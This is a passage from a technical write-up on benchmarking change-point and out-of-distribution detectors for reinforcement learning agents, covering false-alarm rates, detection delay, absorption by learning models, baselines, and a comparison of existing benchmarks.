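The static's average shifts by 50 so that its change, like the clock's jump, is five standard deviations. A shift of 5 would take dozens of steps to detect even with a perfect model, so missing it would be weak evidence against the detector.

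A subtler change alters the noise without changing its average or spread. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents in environments that were noisy from the start. At a random moment, the noise went from being independent at each step to depending on its own earlier values. Individual errors look the same before and after this change, so only a detector that compares errors over time can find it. An ensemble that scored one-step prediction errors did no better than guessing in the simplest environment.

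Anyone repeating this test has to rescale the noise. If each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the total standard deviation grows to 3.2 times that of the fresh noise. Reducing the fresh noise's standard deviation to 31% of its original value keeps the total constant. Without this correction, a detector could pass just by responding to larger errors.

### Running the test

1. Train the model on unchanged episodes and save a frozen copy.
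2. On separate unchanged episodes, set each detector's threshold so that all the detectors have the same false-alarm rate, such as one in 10,000 steps.
3. Run each test episode twice from the same random seed, once with the change and once without. Draw the time of the change at random.
4. Record every alarm, the reading that caused it and the variance predicted for that reading.
5. Repeat this at least 200 times for each case and size of change. The standard error of a detection rate is then at most 3.5 percentage points.

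Comparing a changed episode with its unchanged twin helps rule out scores that rise for reasons other than the change. In the LunarLander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, one detector measured how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart and separated steps before and after a change with an AUC of 0.901. But it also separated early and late steps of unchanged flights with an AUC of 0.812. Its AUC was only 0.539 when changed flights were compared with unchanged flights at the same time step.

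### False alarms, delays and misses

The false-alarm rate is one divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing has changed, but some papers use the term for other quantities. Danesh and Fern measure the share of ordinary steps with an alarm, which was about 10%. Nasvytis and colleagues set a target of 1% for the share of unchanged episodes with any alarm. With episodes of about 200 steps, that target is roughly one alarm in 20,000 steps. Per step, the first rate is therefore about 2,000 times the second, although the percentages differ only by a factor of ten.

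A detector's actual false-alarm rate can also differ from its target, so it needs to be measured. In Nasvytis and colleagues' pseudocode, the running sum resets at zero when the detector is in use but not when the threshold is set. The sum without resets reaches lower peaks, so the threshold is too low. For independent scores, this would raise false alarms from 1% of episodes to about 2%. Their results tables give AUCs and detection times but no measured false-alarm rate.

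A run without any alarms gives only an upper limit on the alarm rate. If none occur in N independent steps, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent steps without an alarm.

Detection delay is hard to interpret when a detector misses some changes. Mittag and colleagues assign a missed change the longest possible delay, 334 steps. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average only over the runs with a detection. Suppose a detector catches half of the changes immediately and misses the rest. Its average delay is 167 steps by the first convention and zero by the second, and neither number describes it well. It is better to report the share of changes missed within a fixed time and, separately, the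 delays for the changes detected in that time.

Frequent false alarms can also make a detector's delay look short, as in Danesh and Fern's results. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva monitored the total reward per episode of two cooperating agents as they learned, and changed the task after 20,000 episodes. One detector, which compared recent smoothed rewards with earlier ones, took 104 episodes on average to respond to a new reward rule. But it had raised about 298 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes, so random alarms at that rate would have arrived sooner on average.

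Their full method measured how quickly the smoothed reward was changing. It took 251 episodes to raise an alarm after the change, but it had raised only about 11 alarms before the change, or about one every 1,900 episodes, so this is better evidence of detection. However, each result comes from three runs, and a detector that succeeds in all three could still miss up to 63% of changes, at 95% confidence.

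### Detection rate against size of change

Plotting the share of changes detected against their size, measured in predicted standard deviations, helps reveal absorption. The designer should draw one curve for the frozen model and others for models that keep learning at different rates.

The table gives approximate values for jumps in the clock, with an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3 at any of the next 50 readings. In the middle columns, the mean stays fixed and the variance moves 1% or 5% of the way towards each new squared error. In the last column, the designer has refitted the mean and variance to stored data, 20% of which comes from after the jump.

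| Jump, in standard deviations | Frozen | 1% updates | 5% updates | Refitted to mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 45% | 18% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | below 1% |

The frozen model raises an alarm in about 13% of such stretches even when nothing changes. The refitted model responds to a jump of ten deviations less often than that. A curve that rises and then falls like this strongly suggests absorption.

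A model can absorb changes even when its curve keeps rising. With 5% updates, the alarm still catches large jumps, but the model absorbs most jumps of two deviations. This shows only in the gap between its curve and the frozen model's. The figures for the updating models assume that the variance follows its average path. In a real test, the variance also fluctuates by chance, so each update rate needs its own threshold to keep the false-alarm rates equal.

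A falling curve can have other causes. Nasvytis and colleagues tested their detector, DEXTER, on minor and severe versions of ten changes, such as a heavier body or an offset added to every action. Its AUC was lower for the severe version of nine of them. DEXTER does not learn after training, so it cannot have adapted to the changes. The researchers point out that it needs a window of readings before it can judge them. A severe fault may also end an episode early, for instance by toppling a balanced pole, which leaves fewer readings. Comparing only runs with the same number of steps after the change would control for these early endings.

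The best evidence of absorption is a curve that falls for the learning model but not for the frozen one when both are run on the same recorded episodes.

### False alarms at low and high predicted variance

An average false-alarm rate can look good because the agent rarely meets the noise. Suppose that the television is on for only 1% of a million unchanged steps. One detector raises an alarm when the screen's raw error exceeds 30, and another does so when its standardized error exceeds 4.2 in either direction:

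| | Steps | Raw error | Standardized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, low predicted variance (grey screen) | 990,000 | 0 | about 26 |
| False alarms, high predicted variance (static) | 10,000 | 27 | about 0.3 |
| False alarms overall | 1,000,000 | 27 | 27 |
| Chance of an alarm per reading after the grey screen shifts by 0.5 | | 0% | 79% |

Both detectors average one false alarm in 37,000 steps. But the raw detector responds only to the static and would miss almost any change in the grey screen. Separate false-alarm rates for low and high predicted variance make this obvious. The designer should split the missed changes the same way.

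Each group needs enough data of its own. If the detector raises no alarms in 10,000 steps of static, the designer can conclude only that its false alarm rate on static is probably below one in 3,300. It makes sense to show the television far more often in the test than the agent would encounter it, then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

Grouping by predicted variance can also put alarms in the wrong group. If the model wrongly predicts a deviation of 1 for the static, the many false alarms from the static count towards a quieter group. In a simulator, the designer can also group the readings by their true variance. A large difference between the two sets of results means the model has misjudged which readings are noisy.

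### Baselines

Comparing the detector with one that uses raw error shows how much scaling helps. A second baseline divides each sensor's error by a fixed deviation, estimated from all of that sensor's training data. This baseline works for the clock, whose noise level is constant. If clocks and televisions always had separate sensors, there would be little need for a variance that depends on the input.

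The simulation includes the power light so that this baseline fails. If the television is on half the time, the screen's fixed deviation is about 7.1. A shift of 0.5 in the grey screen then scores 0.07 instead of 5, while ordinary static exceeds the ±3 threshold on 3.4% of readings instead of 0.27%. A learned variance should beat the fixed one here. If it does not, the model has not learned to use the light to predict the screen's variance.

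A simulator can also supply the true mean and variance from before the change, which allows two more baselines:

- The learned mean with the true variance. If this detects a change that the full model misses, the learned variance is at fault.
- The true mean with the true variance. If this also misses the change, the change is too small for the number of readings or the score is unsuited to it.

Neither baseline should switch to the new rule's true values after the change, because the errors would then look ordinary again.

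### What existing benchmarks cover

Researchers already agree with the part of this design that tests detectors on whole trajectories rather than on isolated inputs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work. None of the benchmarks discussed here covers all seven cases.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, come from statistics and work with recorded data. Their method tests whether the long-run value of each action in each state has changed. The table compares their simulations with the three suites described above:

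| Benchmark | Noise present from the start | Rule change amid that noise | Change inside the noise | Change in noise level alone | Unfamiliar but unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | no | no | no | only noise appearing | no |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | yes | no | yes | only noise appearing | no |
| Li and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | by accident |
| Mittag and colleagues | no | no | no | only noise appearing | no |

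Danesh and Fern's suite usefully starts each change at a random time and avoids changes that make the agent fail at once, because those would be trivial to detect. But it adds noise only as a fault. In two of the seven tasks, the added noise has a positive mean, so a detector could find the shift in the mean without detecting the noise itself.

Nasvytis and colleagues come closest to the crossed design, since they use three strengths of background noise, chosen to reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. However, the change in those environments is always to the noise. They test changes to the physics and the actions only in separate environments without background noise.

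Li and colleagues measure false-alarm and detection rates on the same data. They place a change at step 50 of 100 and apply their test to the most recent 25 to 75 steps. Windows of up to 50 steps contain no change, so any detection there is a false alarm. They use the longer windows, which include the change, to measure the detection rate. They repeat this 100 times, so a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

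A further experiment creates strong, moderate and weak signals by multiplying the effect of the agent's actions by 1, 0.5 or 0.2. Smaller multipliers shrink the change but not the noise, so the experiment cannot show whether false alarms become more common as noise increases. The reported results also give the reward earned by the resulting policy rather than the share of changes detected.

Another of their simulations resembled the unfamiliar room. The rule changed at step 25 of 50, and the test raised too many false alarms on the last 25 steps, even though the rule stayed constant during them. Li and colleagues explain that the first few states after the change were very different from those the system later settled into. Leaving out five steps solved the problem.

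Mittag and colleagues include unchanged flights and vary the severity of one change. As they scaled up the spacecraft's movements by larger amounts, the AUC of their best detector rose steadily from 0.608 to 0.927. But AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so these results could not reveal a falling detection rate. Their ordinary flights are deterministic and have no noisy element that the detector should learn to tolerate. One of their changes, called a regime switch, both shifts the readings and widens their spread, so detecting it does not show which effect the detector responded to.

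Two recent benchmarks have other aims. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which people and AI models freely explore 43 small grid worlds. In one task, they must then report the first step at which observations differ from what the original world would have produced. This works when a change causes something that was previously impossible. The task doesn't cover changes in probability or noise level, such as a door that used to open on 90% of attempts and now opens on 50%, or static that grows stronger, because no single observation marks the change. It also has no separate score for regions that are unfamiliar but unchanged.

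Saberi Khomami and Vassileva include runs without a change and agents that keep learning. But they test only two changes, one to the landmarks' colours and one to the reward, and do not vary the noise or introduce an unfamiliar region. Their detector also uses only rewards, so it can miss a change that barely affects them. When the colours changed, the average reward differed only slightly from that in the unchanged runs, although the agents' learned code for naming the colours might no longer have worked.
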